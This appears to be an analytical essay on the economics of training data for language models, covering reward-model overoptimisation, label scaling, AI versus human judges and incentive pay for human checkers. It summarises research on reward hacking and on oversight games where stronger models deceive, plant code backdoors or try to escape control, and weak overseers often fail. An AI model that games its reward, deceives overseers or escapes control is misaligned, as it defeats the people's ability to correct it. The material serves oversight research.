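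Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Quality, R, peaks at 1 when d = 2, which a developer reaches by picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of about 22,000 raises d to 3 but lowers R to 0.75, so the developer pays for far more computing and gets a worse result. If the developer buys more labels and β falls to 0.2, the peak moves to d = 2.5, or the best of about 1,400 answers, and R rises to 1.25. These values are invented, but the effect of buying more labels matches the direction seen in the experiments, where reward models trained on more comparisons gave higher true quality and less overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons.

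In the same study, reward models of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Larger models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass this threshold, but that result contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may come from the particular setup. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once brought no improvement, while training on four times as many comparisons brought a substantial one. At least in that experiment, a developer could not save on labels by using more computing on the ones it already had.

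Real labellers sometimes choose an answer that only looks right, and the experiments leave out this important source of error. They treated the large reward model's choices as the truth, so every label was correct by definition (apart from ties). If many real labellers make the same mistake, buying more of their labels will teach the model that mistake more thoroughly.

### What later work found

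Later research confirmed that overoptimisation is hard to avoid. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that with these methods the decline can begin before training completes one pass through the data. A larger reward model helps, but *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that using one is not always feasible, because reward models usually start from extensively pretrained language models.

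Developers can also collect fresh comparisons as the model changes and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same amount of training into k rounds should add β·d·log k to the final quality, if α and β stay the same in every round. Three rounds would add about 1.1βd, and doubling that gain would take nine. In the simulations reported in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), overoptimisation diminished from round to round, but the improvements began to level off after three. A developer should therefore have good evidence from its own model before paying for a fourth or fifth set of labels.

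The clearest estimate of what additional labels are worth comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their formula, the achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to:

√(min{log M, K})

M is the number of comparisons, and K is the KL divergence the developer allows, which measures how hard the developer optimises. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so more labels do not help when K is small, nor does more optimisation when M is small.

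The logarithm comes from assuming that the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve. If its standard deviation is σ, the best of N random answers is, on average, about σ√(2 log N) better than a typical one. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so they cannot identify anything better than the best of those 2M. Even better answers are increasingly rare, so finding one takes many more comparisons.

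To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of people. Over that range, the number of labels increases 500-fold, while √(log M) rises by 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. At $1 per comparison, the labels would cost $600 at the low end and $300,000 at the high end. The formula also implies that one more comparison is worth about eleven times as much to a developer that has 10,000 as to one that has 100,000.

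The evidence for steeply diminishing returns is strong, but the exact shape of the curve is less certain. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in results and plain log M explained 99.0%, while a straight line explained only 57%. In tests on larger reward models, √(log M) fit better than log M. But every prompt came with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. A developer that spreads its first 600 comparisons over 600 prompts might see a different curve.

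Under the theory, the extent of optimisation, K, should also grow in line with log M. In best-of-n sampling, K is roughly log n − 1, so a developer that doubles its labels can usefully sample about twice as many answers per prompt.

Diminishing returns depend on how the developer collects its comparisons. Aouad and colleagues assume that it chooses pairs without knowing anything about their quality. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind method that instead chooses pairs where the reward model is uncertain, and updates both the reward model and the language model after every batch of 64 prompts. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched a standard method that used 200,000. At $1 per comparison, it would save more than $180,000.

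That saving is large enough that the method of collection matters as much as the budget. But Asghari and colleagues simulated the human judgments with another reward model, which returns them immediately. In practice, the developer would have to wait for people to label each of about 310 batches before starting the next. Asghari and colleagues also expect one million comparisons under their method to match a billion under the standard one, but this extrapolates far beyond the 200,000 they tested.

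The benefit of more labels also depends on the kind of judgment they record. *WorldPM* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, trained models to predict preferences using about 15 million examples from public forums. With more data, the models got steadily better at spotting deceptive answers, and the larger models improved on questions with definite answers. Agreement with subjective preferences showed no upward trend. A developer that wants to match people's taste may therefore gain little from buying more general preference data.

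### Dividing money between labels and computing

A developer with a fixed budget should buy labels until the last dollar spent on them improves the model as much as the last dollar spent on computing. If another dollar would improve the model more in one of the two, the developer should move money there from the other.

Economists often describe this choice with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Let H be the amount of human data, G the amount of computing and Q the quality of the model:

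Q = [a·G^((s−1)/s) + (1 − a)·H^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how much computing matters. The elasticity s measures how easily one input replaces the other. When s is zero, the developer needs the two in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels. When s is very large, either can do the other's job. (At s = 1 the formula takes a different form, but the results below still hold.)

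Write p_H for the price of a unit of human data and p_G for the price of a unit of computing. Making the last dollar equally productive in both uses requires:

((1 − a)/a) × (G/H)^(1/s) = p_H/p_G

Solving for H/G and multiplying by p_H/p_G gives the ratio of spending on data to spending on computing:

spending on data / spending on computing = ((1 − a)/a)^s × (p_H/p_G)^(1 − s)

Suppose the price of computing falls to a quarter of its current level while the price of human data stays the same, so that p_H/p_G quadruples. If s is 0.5, the spending ratio doubles, since 4^0.5 = 2. The table shows the result for other values.

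| Elasticity s | Effect on the spending ratio when computing becomes four times cheaper |
|---|---|
| 0 | Multiplied by 4 |
| 0.5 | Multiplied by 2 |
| 0.76 | Multiplied by about 1.4 |
| 1 | No change |
| 1.5 | Divided by 2 |
| 2 | Divided by 4 |

For example, a developer might spend $20 million on human data and $100 million on computing, and keep its total at $120 million after the price of computing falls. With s = 0.5, it raises data spending to about $34 million and cuts computing spending to $86 million. It still gets about 3.4 times as much computing as before, and it buys more human data because it needs both. With s = 2, it cuts data spending to less than $6 million because cheaper computing replaces most of the human data.

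Whether human data takes a growing share of budgets as chips improve therefore depends on whether the elasticity s is above or below 1. A single feedback cost ratio is not enough to infer s, since a high ratio might reflect a low s, a large weight on human data or high wages.

### Evidence on the elasticity

The closest available estimate of s is 0.76, which Hao and Merrill derive from the pretraining formula above. It measures how easily a larger model can replace more training text, so it is at best a hint that s is also below 1 for human judgments.

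Experiments disagree on how far computing can replace human labels. When Gao and colleagues reused the same comparisons, extra computing could not replace new labels at all, which suggests that substitution is close to zero. But they also found weak evidence that a larger reward model with less data can resist overoptimisation as well as a smaller one with more data, which implies some substitution. Mallen and Belrose's finding that a larger model needed fewer labels implies some too. AI feedback replaces human work with computing outright.

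Together, these results suggest that s differs between kinds of judgment, although none of them is an estimate of s. It is probably above 1 for judgments a model can already make reliably and below 1 for those only an expert can make. If so, falling computing prices would reduce spending on routine labelling and raise the share that goes to experts. An economic model with a single elasticity for "human data" would not show either change.

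The elasticity may also vary with the size of the budget. The production function assumes that, at given prices, a developer splits a billion dollars in the same proportions as a million. That assumption can fail badly, as in the table from Mallen and Belrose, where the best mixture of two kinds of labels changed completely as the budget grew.

### A theory of profit-optimal training

Hao and Merrill ask more broadly how much a developer should spend on training to maximise profit. In their model, a firm with no competitors chooses the number of parameters n, the amount of training text D and the number of tokens (roughly, words) t it sells. Customers pay more for a better model. Training costs 6nD/E and running the model costs 2nt/E, where E is the amount of computing a dollar buys.

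They assume that quality depends on whichever of n and D is scarcer, so neither can replace the other. This simplifies the elasticity of substitution to zero, from their estimate of 0.76. When text is plentiful, more efficient chips lead the firm to train larger models on more text, and its spending on training generally rises.

The result changes when the firm has no more text to train on. The best model size then depends on the amount of text, D, and no longer on the price of computing. Optimal spending on training is roughly proportional to D²/E, where E is the efficiency of the chips. Doubling the text quadruples optimal spending, because the firm trains a model twice as large on twice as much text. If chips become twice as efficient, optimal spending falls by half, because a larger model would be no better without more text.

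Hao and Merrill do not price human feedback. The data in their model are pretraining text, and they state that training data are free "without loss of generality". That may be acceptable for text from the internet, but the result does not generalize to labels that cost $1 or more. If each unit of data had a price p, the firm would pay pD for D units of data and 6nD/E to train a model of size n on chips of efficiency E. The ratio of data spending to training spending would be pE/(6n), so doubling chip efficiency would double the ratio for a model of a given size. With this cost included, the firm would probably do best to buy less data, and human data would take a growing share of its spending as chips improved.

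Labels can limit how much computing is worth buying, as text does in the data-bound case, but the two limits grow at different rates. In Hao and Merrill's theory, doubling the text quadruples the amount worth spending on training, whereas under the rule from Aouad and colleagues, doubling the labels only doubles the number of answers worth sampling.

Hao and Merrill's conclusion that developers may be spending too much is uncertain because it compares growth in spending with what appears to be growth in the amount of computing. Using one plausible assumption about demand, they calculate that profit-maximising spending should grow by at most a factor of 4.1 a year, and they compare this with training compute, which grows by a factor of 5 a year. They also estimate that computing per dollar improves by a factor of 1.37 a year. Dividing 5 by 1.37 gives spending growth of about a factor of 3.6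 a year, which is below their limit. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of frontier runs grew more slowly still, by a factor of 2.4 a year.

### Demonstrations or preferences

Once a developer has set its budget for human data, it must choose what kind to buy. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (*Balancing the Budget*, 2025) studied how to divide the money between demonstrations and preferences. They carried out more than 1,000 training runs on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, covering four tasks: summarising, giving helpful answers, following instructions and school mathematics. Their budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, and demonstrations made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of each budget.

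Demonstrations alone worked best with fewer than 1,000 examples, but giving preferences a larger share usually worked best with more. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with 75%. At $1 per demonstration and $0.67 per preference, the smaller dataset would cost about $3,800 and the larger one about $18,400.

Training without any demonstrations gave worse results, especially in mathematics. A pretrained model often answered with just a number, and preferences alone did not teach it to write out its reasoning in the required steps. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations solved it and improved results by 15–20% on mathematics and similar tests.

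These comparisons assume that a demonstration costs the same as a preference, so Raghavendra and colleagues repeated the analysis with demonstrations costing between one-fifth and ten times as much as preferences. Preferences were still the better purchase after some initial demonstrations, unless the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than preferences. For human work, they cite prices of $0.50 to $1 per demonstration and $0.67 per preference, and describe the ratio as between 2:1 and 1:1. Those prices actually give ratios between 1.5:1 and 0.75:1, which are still within the range they tested.

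Raghavendra and colleagues also compared the cost of labels with the cost of computing. Training on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a rented chip and cost $1.75, or $0.000175 per example (the figure printed in the paper is $0.00001). At the prices they cite, human demonstrations for the same run would cost thousands of times as much, $5,000 to $10,000. This fits the earlier point that data may be the largest expense for a small team adapting an existing model, though they kept their models small partly so that they could ignore the cost of computing.

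## Replacing human judgments with AI judgments

Human labels are expensive, so developers have good reason to use AI feedback instead. How much this saves depends on how often the AI judge is wrong and whether anyone can detect its errors.

### How a model judges outputs

*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google paper (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), sets out the procedure. The judge is an ordinary language model, prompted with written principles, a text and two candidate answers. For summaries, the principles are coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The judge writes out its reasoning and then answers 1 or 2. Its probabilities for the two numbers become the label, so 0.6 and 0.4 record a weak preference for the first answer. Because models tend to favour an answer based on its position, the developer repeats the comparison with the order reversed and averages the results. The developer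 then trains a reward model on these labels, as with human ones.

People preferred summaries from a model trained on AI feedback to those from a baseline 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human feedback. The difference was not statistically significant. In a test of harmless dialogue, people rated 88% of answers harmless from a model trained on AI feedback and 76% from a model trained on human feedback.

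The AI judge agreed with human preferences on 78% of pairs of summaries, while people agree with one another on 73–77% of such pairs. This comparison favors the model, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human annotator had been confident. Agreement fell to 73.8% with a smaller version of the same model and to 62.7% with the smallest.

### Prices in 2023 and 2026

The price of an AI judgment is the number of tokens the model reads and writes, multiplied by the price of each. Lee and colleagues estimated this for GPT-4 at 2023 prices. One comparison took 830 tokens of input at $0.03 per thousand and 61 tokens of output at $0.06 per thousand. Running it twice, with the options in each order, cost about $0.06. Google's own annotation service charged about $0.11 per 50 words, so having a person read the same 304 words would have cost $0.67. The estimate leaves out the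 cost of training annotators, paying experts and setting up the AI system.

Wages affect the price of AI judgments only through fixed costs, such as writing the principles. More efficient chips and models make each AI judgment cheaper, but a person still needs the same time to read two summaries.

AI judgments had become much cheaper by autumn 2026, when Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, bought 5,003 verdicts from each of several judges. Each verdict applied one rubric criterion to one piece of text. One of the cheapest judges was Jev, a "decision model" that gives probabilities for a fixed list of answers and writes no text. Its verdicts cost $0.063 in total, or about a thousandth of a cent each. Perplexity's Decider, another decision model, cost slightly less. Three ordinary language models cost 29, 66 and 325 times as much as Jev, which is still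 only $0.0004 to $0.004 per verdict.

Judging one criterion takes less work than comparing two summaries, so these figures exaggerate how much the price of an AI judgment has fallen since 2023. Token prices are easier to compare: Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, while GPT-4 cost $30 in 2023, about 700 times as much. Human preferences have not become cheaper, and Lambert's 2026 price is $1 or more for each one.

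### Cost per correct judgment

A cheap judgment is worth little if it is wrong. The obvious way to combine price and accuracy is to divide one by the other:

cost per correct judgment = price per judgment / share of judgments that are correct

This ratio can make an inaccurate judge look cheap. On essays by language learners, Jev gave the same score as the human raters 13.4% of the time, while a single rater matched the others 51.4% of the time. A correct score costs about a hundredth of a cent at Jev's average price and almost $2 from a person who charges $1 per score, but a developer would not know which of Jev's scores were correct.

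Some of these errors are easy to correct. On six of the seven sets of graded scores, Jev and all three language models gave lower scores on average than people did, perhaps because the human raters followed unwritten conventions. If the gap is uniform, a developer can measure it on a small set of human scores and add it to the AI scores. Errors that vary from case to case need a different fix.

The cost of each *additional* correct judgment is a more useful measure, because a developer can tell from it when to stop paying for one method and try another.

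### What repetition can and cannot fix

A developer might try to improve a cheap judge by asking it the same question many times and taking the majority answer. Suppose the judge is always wrong on a share b of cases, because it misunderstands something about them. On the rest it makes random, independent errors. After n attempts, the share of wrong answers is:

error = b + (1 − b) × w(n)

Here w(n) is the chance that most of the n attempts are wrong on a case the judge understands. The table assumes a b of 5%, a random error rate of 20%, and a cost of $0.004 per attempt.

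| Attempts | Cost per case | Cases wrong | Cost per additional correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.004 | 24.0% | – |
| 3 | $0.012 | 14.9% | $0.09 |
| 5 | $0.020 | 10.5% | $0.18 |
| 11 | $0.044 | 6.1% | $0.55 |
| 21 | $0.084 | 5.1% | $3.94 |
| 1,001 | $4.00 | 5.0% | about $4,250 |

The first few repetitions of an AI judgment are very good value. Beyond about 11, paying a person $1 for a judgment may be better value. A thousand repetitions cost more than many human judgments and still don't remove any of the systematic errors.

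Real AI judges may benefit even less from averaging. When Lee and colleagues averaged 16 attempts per comparison, the AI's agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed. They suspect the randomness made the reasoning worse. Using 16 attempts instead of four made almost no difference.

Lambert gives the rule of thumb that human data is high in noise and low in bias. Averaging labels from different people helps with such data because their random mistakes tend to cancel out. AI labels tend to be low in noise and high in bias.

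### Different models make the same mistakes

Asking several different models should help more than asking one model repeatedly, if the models make mistakes on different cases. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer.

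Kohli measured the panel's worth with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. If φ is zero, nine judges are worth nine votes. It was 0.391, so they were worth 2.18. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The same measure for human annotators was 5.79.

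The panel was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than its best member at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the questions, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent, so the 5% in the table above is realistic for at least one task. The questions came from a collection built to study disagreement, and some answers counted as errors may be defensible readings. But differences in question difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only a small part of the gap between 72% and 94%.

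*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. How much a panel adds therefore varies with the models and the task, though in both studies a developer would have paid for far more votes than the number of independent votes they were equivalent to.

Better models may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among accurate models, and among those from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the comparison has to remove that effect. The basic formula is:

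similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each right on 90% of questions and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If the observed figure is 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probabilities the models assign to answers. They found that similarity rose with capability, even between models from different developers.

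Goel and colleagues found that AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The favouritism remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, but the evidence is correlational. If a judge marks as correct the mistakes it would make itself, training a model on its labels will tend to preserve those mistakes.

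### Sending only doubtful cases to people

A mixed scheme uses a model to judge most cases and people to judge those that are difficult for the model. The average cost depends mostly on the share that people judge. If an AI judgment costs $0.004 and a human one $1, sending 10% of cases to people brings the average to about $0.10 per case.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, developed an unusually economical version at Microsoft. It works as follows:

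1. GPT-4o labels every pair of answers in the dataset.
2. A reward model learns from those labels, and then scores the same pairs. For each pair, the developer subtracts the score of the answer GPT-4o rejected from the score of the one it chose.
3. The developer ranks the pairs by this difference. Large positive differences mean that the label fits the general pattern. Small or negative ones suggest a mistake.
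4. Two sharp bends in the ranked curve, the "elbow" and the "knee", mark roughly where reliable labels end and doubtful ones begin. People label pairs from the doubtful end. The most negative pairs, where the label conflicts most strongly with the pattern, do not go to people, and the developer simply reverses their labels.
5. A new reward model trains on the reliable labels and the human ones, which count several times over, and the cycle repeats.

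Xu and colleagues tested this on two public datasets, one of helpful and harmless conversations and one of summaries of Reddit posts. On the conversations, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o alone to 89.6% when people labeled 6% of the data. On the summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% when they labeled 7%. Xu and colleagues describe these results as matching full human annotation. At $1 per label, labeling 6% of the 161,000 conversations would cost about $9,700, compared with $161,000 for all of them.

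The result depended on the human labels. In a version that started from a weaker judge, five rounds without human labels raised accuracy on the conversations from 75.0% to 75.7%, while five rounds with them reached 87.7%. The choice of cases for humans to label also mattered. A model trained on the targeted labels beat a baseline in 58.1% of comparisons, as judged by another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The win rate was 52.5% when the same number of human labels went to random pairs, and 55.7% when humans labeled every pair.

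The 6–7% figure is probably optimistic. Xu and colleagues took their human labels from the existing datasets and cleaned them first. They trained a reward model on all the original labels, reversed those it scored as mistaken (25% for conversations and 20% for summaries), and treated the result as correct. They defend this by showing that a model trained on the cleaned labels performed better. But a reward model had shaped at least a fifth of the "human" labels, which makes them easier for another reward model to predict. Real annotators are less consistent, so they might have to label a larger share.

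### When the model is confidently wrong

Sending humans only the labels the model is uncertain about misses the errors it makes with confidence. If GPT-4o consistently prefers medical answers that sound authoritative, including false ones, the reward model will learn that pattern and give those pairs large positive reward differences, so RLTHF will treat their labels as reliable. A correct label that conflicts with the pattern could get a large negative difference, and RLTHF would then reverse it without human review.

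Xu and colleagues check the confident region, but they sample less than 0.1% of the data. Their main result used a quarter of the conversations, which makes the sample about 40 pairs. If 5% of the confident labels were wrong, 40 random pairs would contain two errors on average and none about 13% of the time. The check would probably reveal a gross misunderstanding of the task, which is its purpose, but not a modest blind spot.

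Asking a second model is little help. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the errors Jev was most confident about and found that the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. The judges included GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so newer models have this problem too. Systems that passed Jev's uncertain cases to a language model beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with the cut-off chosen in hindsight. Some of the shared errors may reflect the raters' unwritten conventions, but a second model would still be little help to a developer who wants to match those raters.

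People can find a model's confident errors by randomly checking cases it doesn't flag as doubtful, but each error costs more to find. Suppose a model is wrong on 15% of cases, and the 20% it flags contain two-thirds of its errors. It is then wrong on half of the flagged cases, so a reviewer who charges $1 per case and makes no mistakes corrects one error for every $2 spent. The model is wrong on only one in 16 of the unflagged cases, so each correction there costs $16.

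Checking a random sample costs much less if the developer only wants to know how common the errors are. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate the judges' accuracy and identify the mistakes they share. With 1,000 such examples and a true error rate of 5%, the estimate will usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of the true rate. The sample does not need to grow with the dataset. If the errors follow a pattern that someone can recognise, rewriting the principles may remove thousands of them at once. Otherwise the developer knows that about 5% of the labels are wrong but not which ones.

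### Supervising a more capable model

AI judges often assess models of similar or lower ability, but a frontier developer may have no trusted judge as capable as the model it is training. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studies this situation with four games in which a weaker model tries to stop a stronger one from deceiving it or escaping control.

They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A gap of 400 points in general ability means that people prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times in eleven. At that gap, they estimated how often oversight would succeed:

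| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate: judge which of two opposed models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia: identify a hidden saboteur by discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code: find a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames: stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses wins half of all debates, so the first result is barely better than chance. Success generally fell further as the gap widened. These estimates already account for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Intermediate steps make each check easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of five steps works 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time.

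The games are simplified, and the deceptive models were instructed to deceive, so the percentages do not transfer to real training. But the results suggest that a cheap judge becomes less reliable as the model it supervises grows more capable relative to the judge.

Labels from a weaker model can still be useful. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones across 15 language tasks. The larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, surpassing the smaller models' 79.2%. The larger models improved most when they and the smaller models made different mistakes. Training on correct labels raised accuracy to 86.3%, so mistakes in the smaller models' labels reduced accuracy by almost four points.

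People can also use a model as an assistant instead of handing the judgment over to it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who consulted an unreliable chatbot on difficult questions did substantially better than the chatbot alone or people working without it. Using a model this way keeps a human check on its errors, but the developer again has to pay for human time.

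### Few human labels, but expensive ones

There is a strong case that human labels will become a small share of the total. AI judgments cost a fraction of a cent each and are getting cheaper. On ordinary tasks such as summarising, they train models about as well as human judgments do. Routing each item to either a person or an AI can cut the human share to a few per cent, and developers can monitor the rest by checking a random sample of fixed size. If a developer needs a million labels and people supply 6%, it pays $60,000 for human labels at $1 each and about $4,000 for AI labels at $0.004 each, compared with $1 million if people supplied them all.

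But people still account for 94% of the spending in that example, which assumes that the remaining human labels cost no more than the average label did. They will probably cost more, because the cases a model cannot judge tend to be hard for ordinary annotators too, and finding the model's confident errors takes someone with subject knowledge that the model lacks. Lee and colleagues, who showed how well AI feedback can work, still say that trained human experts should be the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law.

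If the average price of the 60,000 human labels rose to about $17, the developer would spend as much on human labels as when it bought a million at $1. At $50 each, they would cost $3 million, three times what the developer spent on human labels for routine work. Routing would still be worthwhile, because a million labels at $50 would cost $50 million.

Data vendors' revenue kept growing quickly long after AI judgments became cheap, which fits the view that human work remains expensive. This is only indirect evidence about the human work that remains, because developers might have spent even more on people without AI feedback.

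## Paying people to check carefully when errors are rare

Once models make the routine judgments, the people a developer still pays mostly decide hard cases or check outputs that are usually right. Both jobs need care, which is hard to buy because wages pay for a worker's time, and the worker can spend that time approving outputs without reading them.

### What annotators earn

Some of the best-known annotation work paid very little. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2023) cites a press report that Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and abusive text for ChatGPT's safety system. A July 2026 job advertisement from Claru, *Instruction Following Data Labeler*, offers $20–35 an hour for remote work deciding whether an output follows its instructions and highlighting any part that doesn't.

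Vendors now also recruit people for their professional knowledge. In his announcement, Foody writes that Mercor's network contains more than five million experts, but he does not give their hourly pay. The examples below assume $100 an hour for an expert.

Workers may receive less than the advertised rate. Someone who works 40 hours at $30 an hour and spends another eight on unpaid qualification tests averages $25 an hour. Vendors may also refuse to pay for work they consider careless.

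A worker paid $20 an hour earns $1 for a three-minute check, and the expert earns $25 for fifteen minutes. If contractors receive two-thirds of what the buyer pays, as they did at Mercor according to the leaked documents, the buyer pays $1.50 and $37.50. The buyer gets a careful check for that money only if the worker actually does one.

### Why the bonus rises as errors become rarer

A buyer cannot tell from a label of "correct" whether the worker spent three minutes on it or three seconds. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which the buyer (the principal) pays for effort it cannot see and the worker (the agent) decides how much effort to make. A common remedy is to pay for accuracy, but that works badly when a model suggests the answer first, because a worker who accepts every suggestion is right whenever the model is.

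Suppose a model's output is wrong with probability p. A worker can approve it unread or check it, and checking takes time and attention that the worker values at e. Assume that a worker who checks the output always finds any error and can correct it. The buyer pays a bonus B whenever the final result is right.

- A worker who does not check earns (1 − p)B on average.
- A worker who checks always delivers a right result, and keeps B − e after the cost of checking.

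Checking is worthwhile for the worker if B − e is at least (1 − p)B, which simplifies to:

B ≥ e/p

If a check costs $1, the bonus must be at least $10 when the model is wrong 10% of the time, and at least $100 when it is wrong 1% of the time. A worker who checks is always right, so the buyer pays this bonus on every output and, at a 1% error rate, spends at least $100 for each $1 check.

The bonus, e/p, is too high for many outputs. If an uncorrected error does L dollars of damage, leaving outputs unchecked costs the buyer an average of pL per output. Paying the bonus makes sense only if pL is more than e/p, so L must be more than e/p². With a 1% error rate and a $1 check, that is $10,000. A buyer who could see the worker's effort would pay $1 for the check instead, which would make sense whenever an error would cost more than $100.

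The result assumes that the buyer cannot fine the worker. The worker's incentive to check carefully depends on the difference between the pay for a right result and the pay for a wrong one. Paying $1 for a right result and charging $99 for a wrong one would therefore work as well as a $100 bonus, and would cost the buyer only $1 per output. But one missed error would cancel the pay for 99 correct results, and few annotators would accept those terms. The threat of dismissal can replace the fine if the job is worth keeping, which gives a buyer some reason to offer steady, well-paid work instead of one-off tasks.

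### Imperfect checks and mistaken beliefs

In practice, checks miss some errors. If a check finds an error with probability q, the bonus must be at least e/(pq), so a worker who catches half of the errors needs a bonus of $200 instead of $100. q may also be lower when errors are rare. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites earlier research showing that reviewers check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them.

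Extra effort may also fail to improve the result. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists in which those with an AI diagnostic tool did about as well as those without it, even though the tool alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of them. The radiologists paid attention to the tool, but they gave its predictions too little weight and forgot that these were often based on the same information they had.

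*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) also includes the cost of redoing a task after finding an error, and the chance that the worker's own version is wrong too. If redoing the task costs $5 and succeeds 75% of the time, the required bonus rises from $100 to $140. The paper also shows that a small difference in ability can move even a fully rational worker from doing a task by hand to delegating it, with or without checks.

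Workers respond to what they believe the error rate is, and they may be wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies how mistaken beliefs about a model's ability affect how much effort people make. In the simple model above, a worker who thinks the AI errs once in 1,000 outputs will not check for less than $1,000, even if the true rate is one in 100.

### Other ways to pay for accuracy

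Auditing only some outputs reduces the cost of establishing the right answers but leaves the total bonus unchanged. If a buyer audits 5% of outputs and pays the bonus only on those, each bonus must be 20 times as large. At a 1% error rate, the bonus is $2,000 per audited output, which still averages $100 across all outputs.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version of this result. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct results, and workers care only about average pay, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. For more complicated accuracy-based pay rules, they prove a weaker lower bound, which grows with log(1/p) for the same workers. Under these rules, the payment still rises without limit as errors disappear, but possibly much more slowly.

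Under one such rule, the buyer pays a single bonus for a whole batch, and only if every output is right. In a batch of 100 with a 1% error rate, a worker who checks nothing has a 37% chance of earning the bonus, so a bonus of about $158 makes it worthwhile to check everything. That is $1.58 per output instead of $100.

The saving comes with new problems. The buyer must find out whether all 100 results are right. A careful worker who misses one error in ten would lose the entire payment on nearly 10% of batches. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the bonus for a batch of 100 rises to about $1,050, or $10.50 per output. Batches of 1,000 would bring the cost back to $1.58 per output, but the worker would then lose far more pay for a single mistake.

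### Paying for each error caught

The buyer can instead pay nothing for a right result and a reward R for each real error the worker finds. Checking an output then earns pR on average, so the worker checks if R is at least e/p. The reward is as large as the earlier bonus, but the buyer pays it only when the worker finds a real error.

| Error rate | Bonus or reward needed | Average cost per output, paying for right results | Average cost per output, paying for errors caught |
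|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $10 | $1 |
| 1% | $100 | $100 | $1 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1 |

The proof by Yin and colleagues does not rule this out, because it covers payments that depend only on whether the final result is right. Here the buyer also uses the fact that the model's original answer was wrong.

This scheme requires the buyer to confirm errors. That is easy if a corrected program now passes its tests, but a disputed legal opinion may require a second lawyer. The buyer must also deter false alarms. A worker who flags every output will catch every error without checking anything. At a 1% error rate, this earns the same $1 per output as honest checking. To make blind flagging unprofitable, the buyer must either charge slightly more than $1 for each false alarm or refuse to pay until the worker shows what is wrong.

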